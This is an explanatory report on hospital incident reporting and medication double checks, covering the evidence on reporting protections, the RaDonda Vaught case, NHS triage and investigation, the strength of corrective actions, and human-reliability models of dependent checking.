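Surveys on fear have a similar weakness. *Incident Reporting Behaviours and Associated Factors among Nurses*, a 2015 survey at an Ethiopian university hospital, linked fear of legal penalties and other sanctions to much lower reporting. The nurses described their own habits on a questionnaire, so the link might partly reflect a tendency of more pessimistic nurses to answer questions about both fear and reporting more negatively.

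An experiment in South Australia provides stronger evidence. The researchers surveyed doctors and nurses about what stopped them from reporting, then designed remedies and tried them in 10 hospital units for 40 weeks, with 10 similar units as controls. To reduce fear, they sent reports to a patient safety manager first instead of the nurse in charge of the ward, made it clear that staff could report anonymously, and explained the legal privilege. They also cut the form from three pages to one, opened a 24-hour phone line, taught staff what to report, and sent newsletters about what the reports had revealed.

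On inpatient wards, reports rose by 60 more per 10,000 bed-days than in the control units (95% confidence interval 24 to 97). In emergency departments, reports rose by about 40 per 10,000 attendances. Anonymous reports also increased, and staff were more likely to leave off their names when the incident might reflect badly on their manager, which suggests that at least some of them were afraid. Reporting did not improve in intensive care units, and doctors still wrote only 5% of all reports.

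Because the units got all the changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from protection and how much from the shorter form. The researchers also could not assign the city units at random. Reports doubled in the surgical and medical control units, perhaps because some staff worked in both groups.

Few other studies are even this good. A systematic review by Parmelli and colleagues, summarised in Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, found only four studies that met its standards. One compared units before and after a change and included a control group, and the other three followed reporting rates over time. Reports rose significantly in two of the four, but the reviewers thought the evidence was too weak to guide practice.

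Denmark has tried legal protection nationwide. According to Lundgaard and colleagues, parliament passed the law unanimously, and hospital staff filed 5,740 reports in the first year, when the National Board of Health had expected about 3,000. That is encouraging, but the 3,000 was a forecast, not a measurement of earlier reporting. The law also required staff to report, so immunity may not be the only reason they did. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites an estimate that staff still reported only 4% of incidents. That is no better than the rates in countries without such a law, though the comparison is rough because researchers count different things.

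Protection probably increases reporting somewhat where staff have reason to be afraid, but no study has measured how much it does by itself.

### Whether it reduces harm

More reports help patients only if hospitals act on them. Neither the South Australian experiment nor the Cochrane review measured harm, so neither can show that patients were safer.

The Danish evidence on this is thin. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, reviewed the literature and interviewed people who knew the system well. They found no evidence that the law had improved patient safety, despite the substantial sums spent on reporting. A few years later, the Danish Society for Patient Safety claimed in *Optimisation of the Danish Incident Reporting System* that reporting had "without doubt" contributed to safety, while conceding that staff found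 it cumbersome. The Society had campaigned for the law, so Jensen and colleagues' finding deserves more weight, though a lack of evidence after six years does not prove that the law had no effect.

The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) summarises data from 2,430 US hospitals in which rates of two common catheter infections, injuries from falls, and pressure sores had all returned to pre-pandemic levels or better, while staff also rated the safety culture more highly. Both the rates and the ratings could have improved because the pandemic had eased, so the data do not show that fairer treatment of staff prevented any harm.

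### The RaDonda Vaught case

In late December 2017, Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a brain injury at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and was nearly ready to leave. She needed a scan, and a doctor prescribed a sedative, Versed, to keep her calm. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, searched for it in a computerised drug cabinet by typing "VE", but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. Vaught used an override that gave her a larger selection, typed "VE" again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. This account comes from court documents described in *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* in Becker's Hospital Review.

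She missed several warnings, including that vecuronium is a powder while Versed is a liquid, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022). She gave the injection and left Murphey to be scanned. By the time staff discovered the mistake, Murphey was brain-dead. The hospital's systems also had gaps. Its cabinets showed only generic names, and the radiology department did not yet have the barcode scanners that might have caught the wrong drug, according to ECRI's *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors*.

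Vaught reported her error immediately, and the hospital fired her eight days later. RxToolKit's *RaDonda Vaught's Story*, an account by a commercial vendor, says the hospital did not notify state or federal officials, although the law required it to. Later in 2018 an anonymous caller alerted the federal agency that runs Medicare, which investigated, and prosecutors then charged Vaught with a crime, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Patient Safety Leaders Respond to Prosecution of Medication Error*.

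At the trial in March 2022, the two sides argued over whether she had been reckless. *The Call to Decriminalize Medication Errors* reports that prosecutors listed ten errors, including overlooking a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. Her lawyer replied that she could not have recklessly ignored a danger if she sincerely believed she had the right drug. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

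Recklessness means knowing about a risk and going ahead anyway. Criminal negligence requires only that someone failed to see a serious risk that they plainly should have seen. Just culture reserves punishment for recklessness, and the jury convicted Vaught of something less. The district attorney's office defended the verdict in a statement quoted by Reporting Texas (2022), saying that she had made a series of decisions to ignore her training. Other nurses might also have overridden the cabinet, since some of those whom researchers later interviewed said that doing so was an everyday necessity. Missing so many warnings after the override is harder to excuse, and Vaught told the state nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted".

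Protecting her report would probably not have kept her out of court. Under the FAA's terms, an accident cancels both the confidentiality and the waiver, and the obvious hospital equivalent of an accident is a patient's death. The Danish law would have stopped the authorities from acting on her report, but not on a separate complaint from the family. Legal privilege would not have covered the recording prosecutors played to the jury, in which she admitted the error to law enforcement officials.

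In March 2024 Kentucky became the first US state to give health workers immunity from criminal prosecution for unintentional errors, with exceptions for wilful or malicious harm, according to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024). The immunity applies whether or not the worker reports the error, so it removes one reason to stay silent but adds no incentive to report.

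### What happened to reporting after the verdict

The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN, 2022) said the conviction would damage timely and honest reporting of errors, and the American Nurses Association called it a dangerous precedent.

Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one American teaching hospital between May and July 2022. All of them thought publicity about the trial might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. This is good evidence that the fear was real and that managers' treatment of nurses contributed to it. But eight volunteers can't show how common the fear was, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone reported fewer errors.

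The available counts of incident reports rose after the verdict. A year later, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic told Becker's Hospital Review that their staff were reporting more errors than before. Hackensack had meanwhile linked its reporting form to its patient records and begun rewarding staff for reporting near misses, and both systems had fewer COVID-19 patients. Pennsylvania health facilities submitted 315,418 reports in 2024, 9.5% more than in 2023, according to *Patient Safety Trends in 2024* (Kepner and Jones, 2025).

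These figures are evidence against a large, lasting, nationwide collapse in reporting, but much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Both hospital systems were making it easier to report at the time, Pennsylvania's figures may not reflect what happened in Tennessee, and an increase between 2023 and 2024 doesn't rule out a drop in 2022. The total could also rise while nurses hid the few errors that might put them on trial, because most reports concern minor incidents. In Pennsylvania, 96% concerned events that were not classed as serious. Record reviews from before and after the verdict could show whether nurses became less willing to admit serious errors.

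## What hospitals do with the reports they get

Suppose the nurse from the earlier example reports that she ran a child's stronger morphine syringe at the rate meant for the weaker one. The hospital must then decide how urgent her report is, group it with similar ones, find out how the mix-up happened, recommend a remedy, get the ward to adopt it and tell her what came of her report. Hospitals have trouble with every step, probably most with choosing a remedy that works.

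### England's reporting systems

From 2003, English hospitals sent copies of their incident reports to the National Reporting and Learning System, the world's largest collection of such reports. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) counted about 5.9 million reports from acute hospitals in the system's first ten years.

NHS England closed that system in June 2024 because its technology was ageing. The replacement, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, had been taking reports since July 2021. Hospitals used to upload their reports by hand, usually about three or four weeks after the incident, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report* (2026). Now a report typically reaches the national database on the day of the incident. Patients and the public can also submit reports.

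The new service received 829,300 records between January and March 2026, or more than 9,000 a day, according to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026). Nearly all described incidents, though 11,381 described good care. Every NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) sent reports. Only 9% of general practices did, so the database contains little about what goes wrong in family doctors' clinics.

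### Triage and classification

Nobody can study 9,000 reports a day closely, so reviewers use the reporter's grade of harm to find the most serious ones first. In early 2026, staff graded 94% of incidents as causing little or no physical harm. They graded 7,737 as severe or fatal, or about 86 a day.

These grades are often wrong. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* examined 81 surgical incidents that staff at a Scottish teaching hospital had put in the most serious category. By the hospital's own criteria, 19 did not belong there, and 31 of the reports lacked vital information. The review covered only incidents in that category, so it can't show how many serious incidents staff had graded too low.

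After England changed its reporting system, the monthly number of reports graded fatal rose from 558 to 1,273 and the number graded severe from 642 to 1,199, while reports of no harm rose by only 3%. NHS England thinks it unlikely that actual harm to patients rose this much. Hospitals used to check the grades before uploading them, but the new system records the reporter's first choice directly. Staff may also have found the new form unfamiliar, or recorded fewer minor incidents. If these explanations are right, the new software roughly doubled the number of reports given priority for review.

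Even an accurate grade can be a poor guide to what a hospital could learn from a report. If the child tolerates five times the intended dose of morphine, the nurse will correctly select "no harm", and her report will be filed with hundreds of thousands of others, even though the same mix-up could kill the next child.

Classifying the reports is also difficult. A category such as "wrong dose" covers a nurse's mistake with a syringe, a doctor's misplaced decimal point and a misprogrammed pump, which need different remedies. Categories also differ between organisations. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) describes an attempt to combine reports about the blood thinner heparin from three large American programmes, which each used different terms to classify errors. Howell and colleagues suspect that the most useful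 information is in the free text, where staff describe what happened in their own words.

### Investigation

Aviation's reporting schemes grew out of decades of routine accident investigation. When an airline learns of a faulty part, investigators are already in place to find out how the fault arose and which other aircraft have it. The report only starts their inquiry, so it can be brief and even partly wrong. Hospitals adopted the forms and databases without a comparable body of investigators, then put much of their effort into collecting more reports. If a hospital receives its fiftieth report of the same syringe mix-up, its staff are clearly willing to report, but nobody has fixed the problem.

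Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, made this argument in 2016. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply from a group that had analysed more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care, agrees that hospitals should not simply aim for more reports. But the group had learned useful things from the reports and saw an opportunity to target particular disciplines or professions. The two views are compatible, because a pattern across many reports can show investigators where to look.

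Requiring hospitals to investigate incidents is not enough either. From 2010, England's Serious Incident Framework told trusts to investigate every incident that met its definition of serious, in most cases within 60 working days. For *Closing investigations* (2025), Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six trusts about working under the framework. Many described trying to meet deadlines and mark cases "green", meaning complete, because outside bodies tracked overdue cases. Trusts could not predict their workload because the framework tied investigations to how badly a patient had been hurt. The interviews took place while England was replacing the framework, which may have made staff more willing to criticise it, but people in several roles and trusts gave similar accounts.

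The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, launched in August 2022, replaced it. Trusts no longer have to investigate every event that results in harm, as Nottingham University Business School explains in its summary of a three-year national evaluation that Macrae jointly leads. They can hold a short team discussion about one incident and use the time they save to investigate another thoroughly. Investigators are also supposed to look at how equipment, staffing and surroundings contributed to an error instead of searching for a single root cause.

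Staff like the new approach but often lack the skills and time to carry it out, according to HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*. HSSIB succeeded HSIB, which investigated the dalteparin overdose. By July 2025, 21,952 people had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had finished it. For most of them, it was their only training in the method. Some trusts had hired dedicated investigators, while at others staff attended training in their own time. HSSIB interviewed only its own investigators and teachers, so its impressions of trusts are second-hand, though the teachers hear from hundreds of NHS staff.

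Health Innovation Network's *GP PSIRF Year 2 Formative Evaluation Report* (2026) also found broad support at general practices that tried the framework. It drew on 36 survey responses and interviews or focus groups with 30 people at the pilot sites. Staff support can't show whether investigations now prevent more harm.

### Strong and weak corrective actions

Safety specialists rank remedies by how much they depend on people behaving perfectly. Strong remedies remove the hazard or make the error hard to commit, while weak ones, often called administrative controls, rely on people to remember and follow a rule. Here are four possible remedies for the syringe mix-up, from strongest to weakest.

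| Action | What still has to go right |
|---|---|
| Stop stocking the stronger syringe on wards that don't need it | The pharmacy keeps it off those wards |
| Give the two strengths labels of different colours | The nurse notices the colour and knows what it means |
| Add a reminder to the ward's policy | Every nurse reads it, remembers it and has time to follow it |
| Retrain the nurse who made the error | She remembers the lesson, and no other nurse makes the same mistake |

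Weak actions are tempting because a ward manager can usually take them alone, quickly and cheaply. Removing the syringe might require agreement from the pharmacy, the doctors and the budget manager. Some hazards can't be removed, and new staff always need training. But a hospital that responds to each error with another reminder leaves the hazard in place and gives its staff more to remember.

Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, counted the remedies proposed in investigations at a large English mental health trust. They compared seven investigations from 2022, chosen at random from 28 under the old framework, with all seven that the trust completed in 2024 under the new one. The newer investigations averaged 1.73 out of 2 on the researchers' quality scale, up from 1.09, and involved patients and families more. They also proposed more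 remedies, 136 in total compared with 57.

Most of the remedies in both groups were administrative controls, the least effective category. Nearly half of those in the newer reports were instructions to follow an existing standard, updates to a procedure or checks that staff were complying with one. One was for professionals to show "in-depth professional curiosity". The older remedies included a plan to install lockers for personal mobile phones, but none of the newer ones changed the physical surroundings.

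Fourteen investigations at one trust are a small sample, and mental health services may have fewer hazards that redesign could remove than operating theatres. Still, better investigations evidently don't guarantee stronger remedies, and faster ones don't either. *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services* found that health facilities in South Africa's Western Cape closed their most serious cases in a median of four days, but mostly tried to change how staff behaved.

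Many reports lead to no proposed remedy. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of the reports that staff had processed included a written recommendation on how to prevent a repeat.

### Two hazards designed out

Stavropoulou and colleagues describe two examples of stronger remedies at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. A surgical unit there gave "good catch" awards to staff who reported hazards and helped to prevent them. This led the unit to remove its vials of high-concentration heparin, so that a nurse in a hurry could no longer pick one up by mistake. When the unit's staff wrote up the scheme, the improvements linked to 25 of 29 awards were still in place.

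The other example comes from radiotherapy. A patient's treatment plan can contain several fields, each with its own radiation beam settings, and staff sometimes delivered them out of sequence. The department's physicists began hiding the fields that a patient did not currently need, so that staff could not select them by mistake. Nobody reported another out-of-sequence treatment after that. Such errors could have gone unnoticed or unreported, but it is easy to believe that hiding the fields prevented them.

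### Telling the reporter what happened

The nurse who reported the syringe may never hear what the hospital did about it. Lack of feedback was the most common complaint in the South Australian survey of doctors and nurses, and in one study that Stavropoulou and colleagues reviewed, most respondents believed that nobody had investigated the incidents they reported. If the hospital has moved the syringes, telling her takes almost no effort and gives her a reason to report again.

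Howell and colleagues found that English hospitals filed slightly more reports when their staff said they heard about changes made in response. The correlation was only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hospitals that take safety seriously may both give feedback and encourage reporting, so the feedback may not have caused the extra reports.

### Whether reporting makes care safer

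Stavropoulou and colleagues found 43 studies of incident reporting published between 1999 and early 2014. Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as record review, and gave no strong evidence that reporting worked better. The other 35 examined what the reports led to. In 33 of them, hospitals or national bodies had corrected something, for example by changing a label or a guideline. The reviewers found little evidence that patients suffered less harm or that the corrections lasted.

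Many hospitals never checked whether their remedy had worked. Twelve studies described staff training, and only one reported evidence that it had reduced errors. Another found that classes on preventing incompatible blood transfusions did not change the error rate. All four studies in which hospitals introduced new technology reported success. Hospitals are more likely to publish successes than failures, and the reviewers did not exclude weak studies, so even these modest results may overstate how well the remedies worked.

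Some studies used the number of reports to measure improvement, which is risky because the number also depends on what share of incidents get reported. A secure psychiatric hospital in Wales used its reports to find the hours when violence and self-harm were most common, then changed its staffing and started therapy groups. Reported incidents fell significantly over two years. The fall is fairly credible because violence is hard to overlook and staff are often the victims. A similar fall in reports of wrong doses would be much weaker evidence of improvement, because wrong doses are easier to miss.

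Reporting seems to work best where everyone agrees on what to report and somebody has the power to act on it. The US Food and Drug Administration collected reports of suspected drug reactions from 1969 to 2002 and added many warnings to labels. Over the same period, 75 drug products were withdrawn for safety reasons, which protects every patient, whether or not their doctor has read the warning. Within a hospital, Stavropoulou and colleagues thought reporting was most effective when clinical teams ran it themselves as part of a larger safety programme, but this makes the effect of reporting alone hard to isolate. One American hospital group's death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 26% after it introduced a reporting system, but it was making many other improvements at the time.

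Regulators have also tried to use the number of reports to judge which hospitals are safe. Howell and colleagues tested this by comparing English hospitals' reporting rates in 2011 with their death rates, adjusted for the patients they treated, and with patients' ratings of their care. They found no significant relationship with either, and concluded that reporting rates should not be used to assess a hospital's safety. Most hospital deaths are not the result of errors, so adjusted death rates are a crude measure of safety, and the comparison can't prove that reporting rates contain no information about it.

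The paper's summary also states that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims. But the paper's tables show no significant link between claims and the overall reporting rate, so this finding deserves little weight.

In early 2026, acute trusts reported between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, and NHS England warns that a low rate does not necessarily mean a safe hospital.

### Using language models to read the reports

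A language model could read the free text of every report, which no team of people has time to do. It might flag that 50 reports filed under "wrong dose" mention the same syringe, or prompt a nurse to add where the syringes were stored while she is still writing her report. Some health care organisations already use AI tools for related work, according to IHI, the institute behind the Global Trigger Tool, but there is little real-world evidence of either benefits or harm.

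Hospital quality leaders in IHI's network disagree about using AI models to analyze incident reports. Some expect earlier warnings and faster learning across large numbers of reports. Others worry that a model will oversimplify complex events because it has only the written report to work from. If the nurse didn't mention that two syringes were in the same drawer, even an accurate summary will omit it, and an inaccurate one may include an invented cause. IHI also warns that a hospital might accept the model's analysis in place of a discussion among the people who know the ward.

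Missed reports would be a particular danger if hospitals used a model for triage. About 1% of English incident reports record severe harm or death. Suppose that 100 reports in a batch of 10,000 are this serious, and that a model detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

reports flagged = 95 + 5% × 9,900 = 95 + 495 = 590

Staff would have 590 reports to read instead of 10,000, although five out of six would be false alarms. The model would also miss five serious reports, which might then go unread. If staff spot-checked 1,000 of the 9,410 unflagged reports, they would find about half a missed report on average, so they would often find none and might wrongly conclude that the model misses nothing. A hospital would learn more by first testing the model on several hundred serious reports that experts had already identified.

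## How a second check works, and when it fails

Whether a double check stops an error depends largely on what the second nurse does, and nurses don't agree on what that should be. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which 40% of children's nurses described a double check as two people doing the task separately and comparing answers. Another 34% thought it meant that one nurse does the task and a colleague checks her work.

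### An independent check, step by step

Take the 20 kg child from the earlier example, who should get 10 micrograms of morphine per kilogram per hour. The first nurse has loaded the syringe and programmed the pump but has not started it. She asks a colleague to check the morphine and doesn't mention any numbers. The checker then works through these steps, starting from the original order, as the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends:

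1. She reads the doctor's order and the recorded weight, and asks herself whether the child in the bed could plausibly weigh 20 kg.
2. She compares the ordered dose with the hospital's usual starting dose of 10 and its maximum of 40. Then she multiplies: 20 × 10 = 200 micrograms an hour.
3. She looks up the syringe for a child of this weight, which contains 200 micrograms per millilitre, and divides: 200 / 200 = 1 mL an hour. She writes this down.
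4. She checks the child's wristband, reads the drug and strength on the syringe label, and reads the units and rate on the pump.
5. The two nurses compare results. If they disagree, both go back to the order, since either of them could be wrong.

### The same check, primed

In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says it is the 10 mg one, running at 1 mL an hour. The checker glances at the pump, sees a 1 and signs. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) describes an even weaker version, in which one person reads out each item and the other just nods.

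The table compares the two methods on five errors.

| Error | Independent check | Primed check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recorded the weight in pounds, as 44 kg | Catches it only if the checker doubts the weight or reweighs the child | Very unlikely to catch it |
| The doctor ordered 100 micrograms per kilogram instead of 10 | Catches it if she compares the order with the usual dose | Catches it only if the number strikes her as odd |
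| The first nurse miscalculated the rate as 2 mL an hour | Catches it, because the checker gets 1 | Misses it if she just follows her colleague's working |
| The first nurse picked up the 50 mg syringe | Catches it if she reads the label properly | Can catch it, but she has just heard "10 mg" |
| The first nurse set the pump to milligrams | Catches it if she reads the units | Can catch it, but the digits look right |

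A primed check can still catch errors that are visible on the syringe or the pump. It is much worse at catching calculation errors, because the checker never does the calculation. A hospital consultant quoted by Ramasamy and colleagues said that people who check by following a colleague's calculation "will just follow the error".

The first two errors in the table are hard to catch with either method because, as in the dalteparin case, the order itself is wrong. Judging an order is harder than matching a label to it. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and they were more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it. Telling people to think harder may not help much. In a chemotherapy simulation that Patient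 Safety Solutions summarises, a checklist reminder to "think critically" made almost no difference to the errors nurses caught.

### If the two nurses' misses are independent

Let p be the share of doses that the first nurse gets wrong, and m the share of those errors that the checker misses. The share of doses that are still wrong after the check is then:

errors left = p × m

Suppose nurses prepare 10,000 doses and get 100 wrong, so the error rate p is 1%. If the checker misses one error in ten, 10 wrong doses reach patients.

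According to Patient Safety Solutions, ISMP Canada argued for independent checks by calculating that a second check would cut an error rate of 5% to 1 in 400. Multiplying 5% by 5% gives that figure, but only if the checker misses one error in twenty and is no more likely to miss the errors her colleague found hard to avoid than any others.

That second assumption is usually false. If a smudged label misled the first nurse, it will probably mislead the checker too. The checker's miss rate has to be measured on the errors the first nurse made, which may be harder to spot than errors picked at random.

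### If they are not

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have the same problem when one operator checks another's work. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft for the US nuclear regulator, divided dependence into five levels and gave a formula for each. The formulas in the final 1983 edition, reproduced in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026), agree with the draft's table of values.

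In the formulas, N is the checker's basic miss rate, meaning the share of errors she would miss if her colleague's mistake did not influence her. The last column shows how many of the 100 wrong doses would get past a checker whose N is 0.1.

| Dependence | Checker's miss rate | With N = 0.1 | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 14.5 |
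| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 22.9 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100 |

All five formulas have the same structure. If d is the degree of dependence, then:

miss rate = d + (1 − d) × N

One way to read this is that the checker always misses a fraction d of the errors and catches the rest at her normal rate. The fraction is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. For example, suppose 20 of the 100 errors come from a wrong weight in the record, which the checker also relies on. She misses all 20, plus a tenth of the other 80, so 28 errors get through.

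Under high dependence, replacing the checker with someone ten times as careful, so that N falls from 0.1 to 0.01, reduces the errors left only from 55 to 50.5. Keeping the same checker and lowering dependence from high to low reduces them to 14.5. Hospitals that respond to a missed error by telling checkers to be more careful are therefore often trying to lower N when reducing dependence would catch more errors.

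Dependence also changes ISMP Canada's result. With the same two error rates of 5%, about 1 dose in 205 is still wrong if dependence is low, and 1 in 38 if it is high.

### How far to trust the formulas

Swain and Guttmann chose the values largely by judgement. They first tried spacing the levels evenly, which put low dependence about a quarter of the way from zero to complete, but the jump from zero to low seemed far too large. They called the replacements interim values and told analysts to use real data wherever they had any. Yang and Park point out that engineers have used the formulas unchanged for over four decades.

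They also tried to estimate d from data. Students ran a simulated reactor, and the researchers looked at how often a student who failed at one action also failed at a later one. If c is that share, the formula above can be rearranged:

d = (c − N) / (1 − N)

For the eight pairs of actions listed, d ranged from about 20% to 100%, always above the handbook's moderate level. But each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed at both actions, and d would have been zero for any pair in which no student did. The same student also performed both actions, whereas a double check involves two people. The results give reason to doubt the handbook's exact values, but they don't provide better ones for nurses.

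In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model of how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. Thinking about a ward this way is more useful than arguing over whether 1/7 is the right number.

Swain and Guttmann thought dependence increased when tasks were close together in time and place, and when the people doing them were similar in training, status and responsibility. Two nurses on one ward who check the same syringe a minute apart meet nearly all of these conditions, so they would probably score fairly high on dependence. Swain and Guttmann regarded full independence between a worker and a checker as very unusual, and complete dependence as unlikely too.

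### Seeing what one expects to see

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes and overlook evidence that doesn't. A checker who has just heard "10 mg" is more likely to misread a 50 mg label as 10 mg. She may also stop reading once the first few details look correct.

In the rail experiment, McMullan and colleagues found that people who checked independently identified misrouted trains more accurately than those who checked together. This supports keeping checkers apart, but it can't show how much of the difference came from confirmation bias, because people who work together may also distract each other or make less effort. The benefit on a ward could be much larger or smaller, since the participants were looking for trains in a 32-minute simulation.

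Separating the nurses doesn't help if both read the same misleading information. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a man who checks his own tax return. If he adds a column from the bottom instead of the top, he will probably catch slips in his arithmetic. But if he wrote a 3 that looks like an 8, he may well read it as an 8 both times. Similarly, suppose a child on a ward weighs 13 kg, but the handwritten figure looks like 18. Both nurses calculate a morphine dose of 180 micrograms an hour instead of 130. They have followed the procedure, and their agreement makes them more confident in a dose that is 38% too high.

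The tax example also shows that dependence varies by type of error. If the man waits a day and redoes his return from scratch, his arithmetic errors will be nearly independent of those in the first attempt. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misunderstand it again. Similarly, a second nurse can be a good check on multiplication but a poor one on the meaning of an unclear order.

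### Deferring to a colleague

A junior nurse may doubt a senior colleague's dose and sign anyway. One senior nurse quoted by Ramasamy and colleagues found it annoying when new graduates wanted to double check drugs properly on a busy shift, and described her reaction as "just trust me on this one". Patient Safety Solutions notes that staff also defer to colleagues who seem more skilled, such as those who do sums quickly in their heads.

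This makes it difficult to choose a good pair. Two nurses with the same training may share the same misconceptions, as the nuclear handbook suggests, while a junior nurse paired with a senior one may see the problem and say nothing. These accounts of deference come from staff describing their own workplaces, so they are good evidence that it happens, but they don't show how many errors get through because of it.

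### Leaving it to the other person

Social loafing means putting in less effort because somebody else shares the task. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and did not expect feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the two partners' results were no better than those of one person working alone.

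The loafing disappeared when participants expected individual feedback, and pairs then did better than people working alone. This suggests that people loaf when nobody will know what they personally missed. Two signatures on a drug chart record who took part in a check, but not how well either person checked.

How much people loaf also seems to depend on their partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier experiments in which people loafed when their partner performed well, but not when the partner was only moderately reliable. Some worked harder to compensate for a poor partner. If nurses behave the same way, they check the work of a ward's most trusted nurse least carefully. She makes fewer errors than her colleagues, but each one is more likely to reach a patient.

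### Interruptions and rare errors

Nurses often check drugs in bad conditions. One told researchers about a tiny drug room where five or six nurses stood back to back, checking each other's doses and sometimes getting confused. Patient Safety Solutions lists interruptions among the main causes of missed errors, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. McMullan and colleagues deliberately interrupted participants in a short simulation and found no association between interruptions and performance. One simulation can't settle the question, and being called away to another patient may be more disruptive than anything in the experiment.

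The rarity of errors is probably a bigger problem. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Swain and Guttmann describe something similar in control rooms, where operators are most likely to notice an abnormal reading when they first look over the displays. After that, they quickly become less likely to notice one, because they are tired and expect all to be well.

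One in a hundred is also the error rate in the example of 10,000 doses. Checking a syringe is a different task from searching an image, so Wolfe's percentages may not apply to a nurse. But if her basic miss rate were 30% instead of 10%, she would miss 30 of the 100 errors with no dependence and 65 with high dependence. Making the first nurse more accurate would still reduce the total number of errors, but the checker might find the remaining ones harder to notice because they would be rarer.

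### When the first nurse relies on the check

The formulas assume that the first nurse makes the same number of errors whether or not a colleague will check her work. But she might be less careful if she expects the colleague to catch her mistakes. Ramasamy and colleagues quote a doctor who worried that staff "could become a bit complacent" when several people check a drug. In the studies they reviewed, some nurses said they took more care when they checked alone, because they knew they were solely responsible.

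A second check could also make the first nurse more careful, because she may not want a colleague to find her mistakes. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, tested how people's position in a system with backups affected their work on a routine error-checking task. They found that backups could make people feel more or less accountable, depending on the arrangement, and that accountability could make people more accurate and lead them to spend longer on the task. So it probably matters whether the first nurse expects to hear about the errors her colleague catches.

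If the first nurse relaxes because she knows that a check will follow, the harm depends on the quality of the check. Suppose she makes 150 errors instead of 100. An independent checker who misses a tenth of them leaves 15, far fewer than the 100 she would make with no check. With high dependence, 82.5 errors remain, so most of the benefit is lost. If she made 182 errors, a highly dependent check would leave about 100, and two nurses would do no better than one careful nurse working alone.

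## What trials and ward observations found

Hospitals required double checks for decades before anyone counted how many errors the second nurse catches. Researchers have since planted errors in simulations and counted how many the nurses found. They have also watched nurses give medicines to patients and compared each dose with the doctor's order.

### The evidence behind the policy

Alsulami and colleagues searched six databases for research on double checking up to October 2010 and found 16 articles, most of which reported what nurses thought of the practice. Only one was a randomised trial on real wards.

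That trial, published in 1992, covered three Australian wards for elderly patients. One ward had two nurses give each medicine for 23 weeks and then one nurse for another 23. A second ward did the reverse, and a third used two nurses throughout. Over about 129,000 doses of tablets, inhalers, creams and similar medicines, the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse therefore prevented about one error in every 1,160 doses. The researchers estimated that working alone would save 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so preventing one error took about 20 hours.

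The trial's main weakness is that it relied on patients' charts and incident reports to find errors. Observers who watch nurses typically find errors in 20% to 25% of doses. This trial found them in about 0.3%, so it probably missed nearly all of them. Two nurses who make a mistake together may be more or less willing to report it than one nurse, which would change the recorded rate without changing the number of errors. Recorded errors fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because staff knew that researchers were counting them.

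A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies. It rated only three as good, and one of those measured how often nurses followed the policy, without testing whether the policy worked. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The review concluded that the evidence was too limited to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

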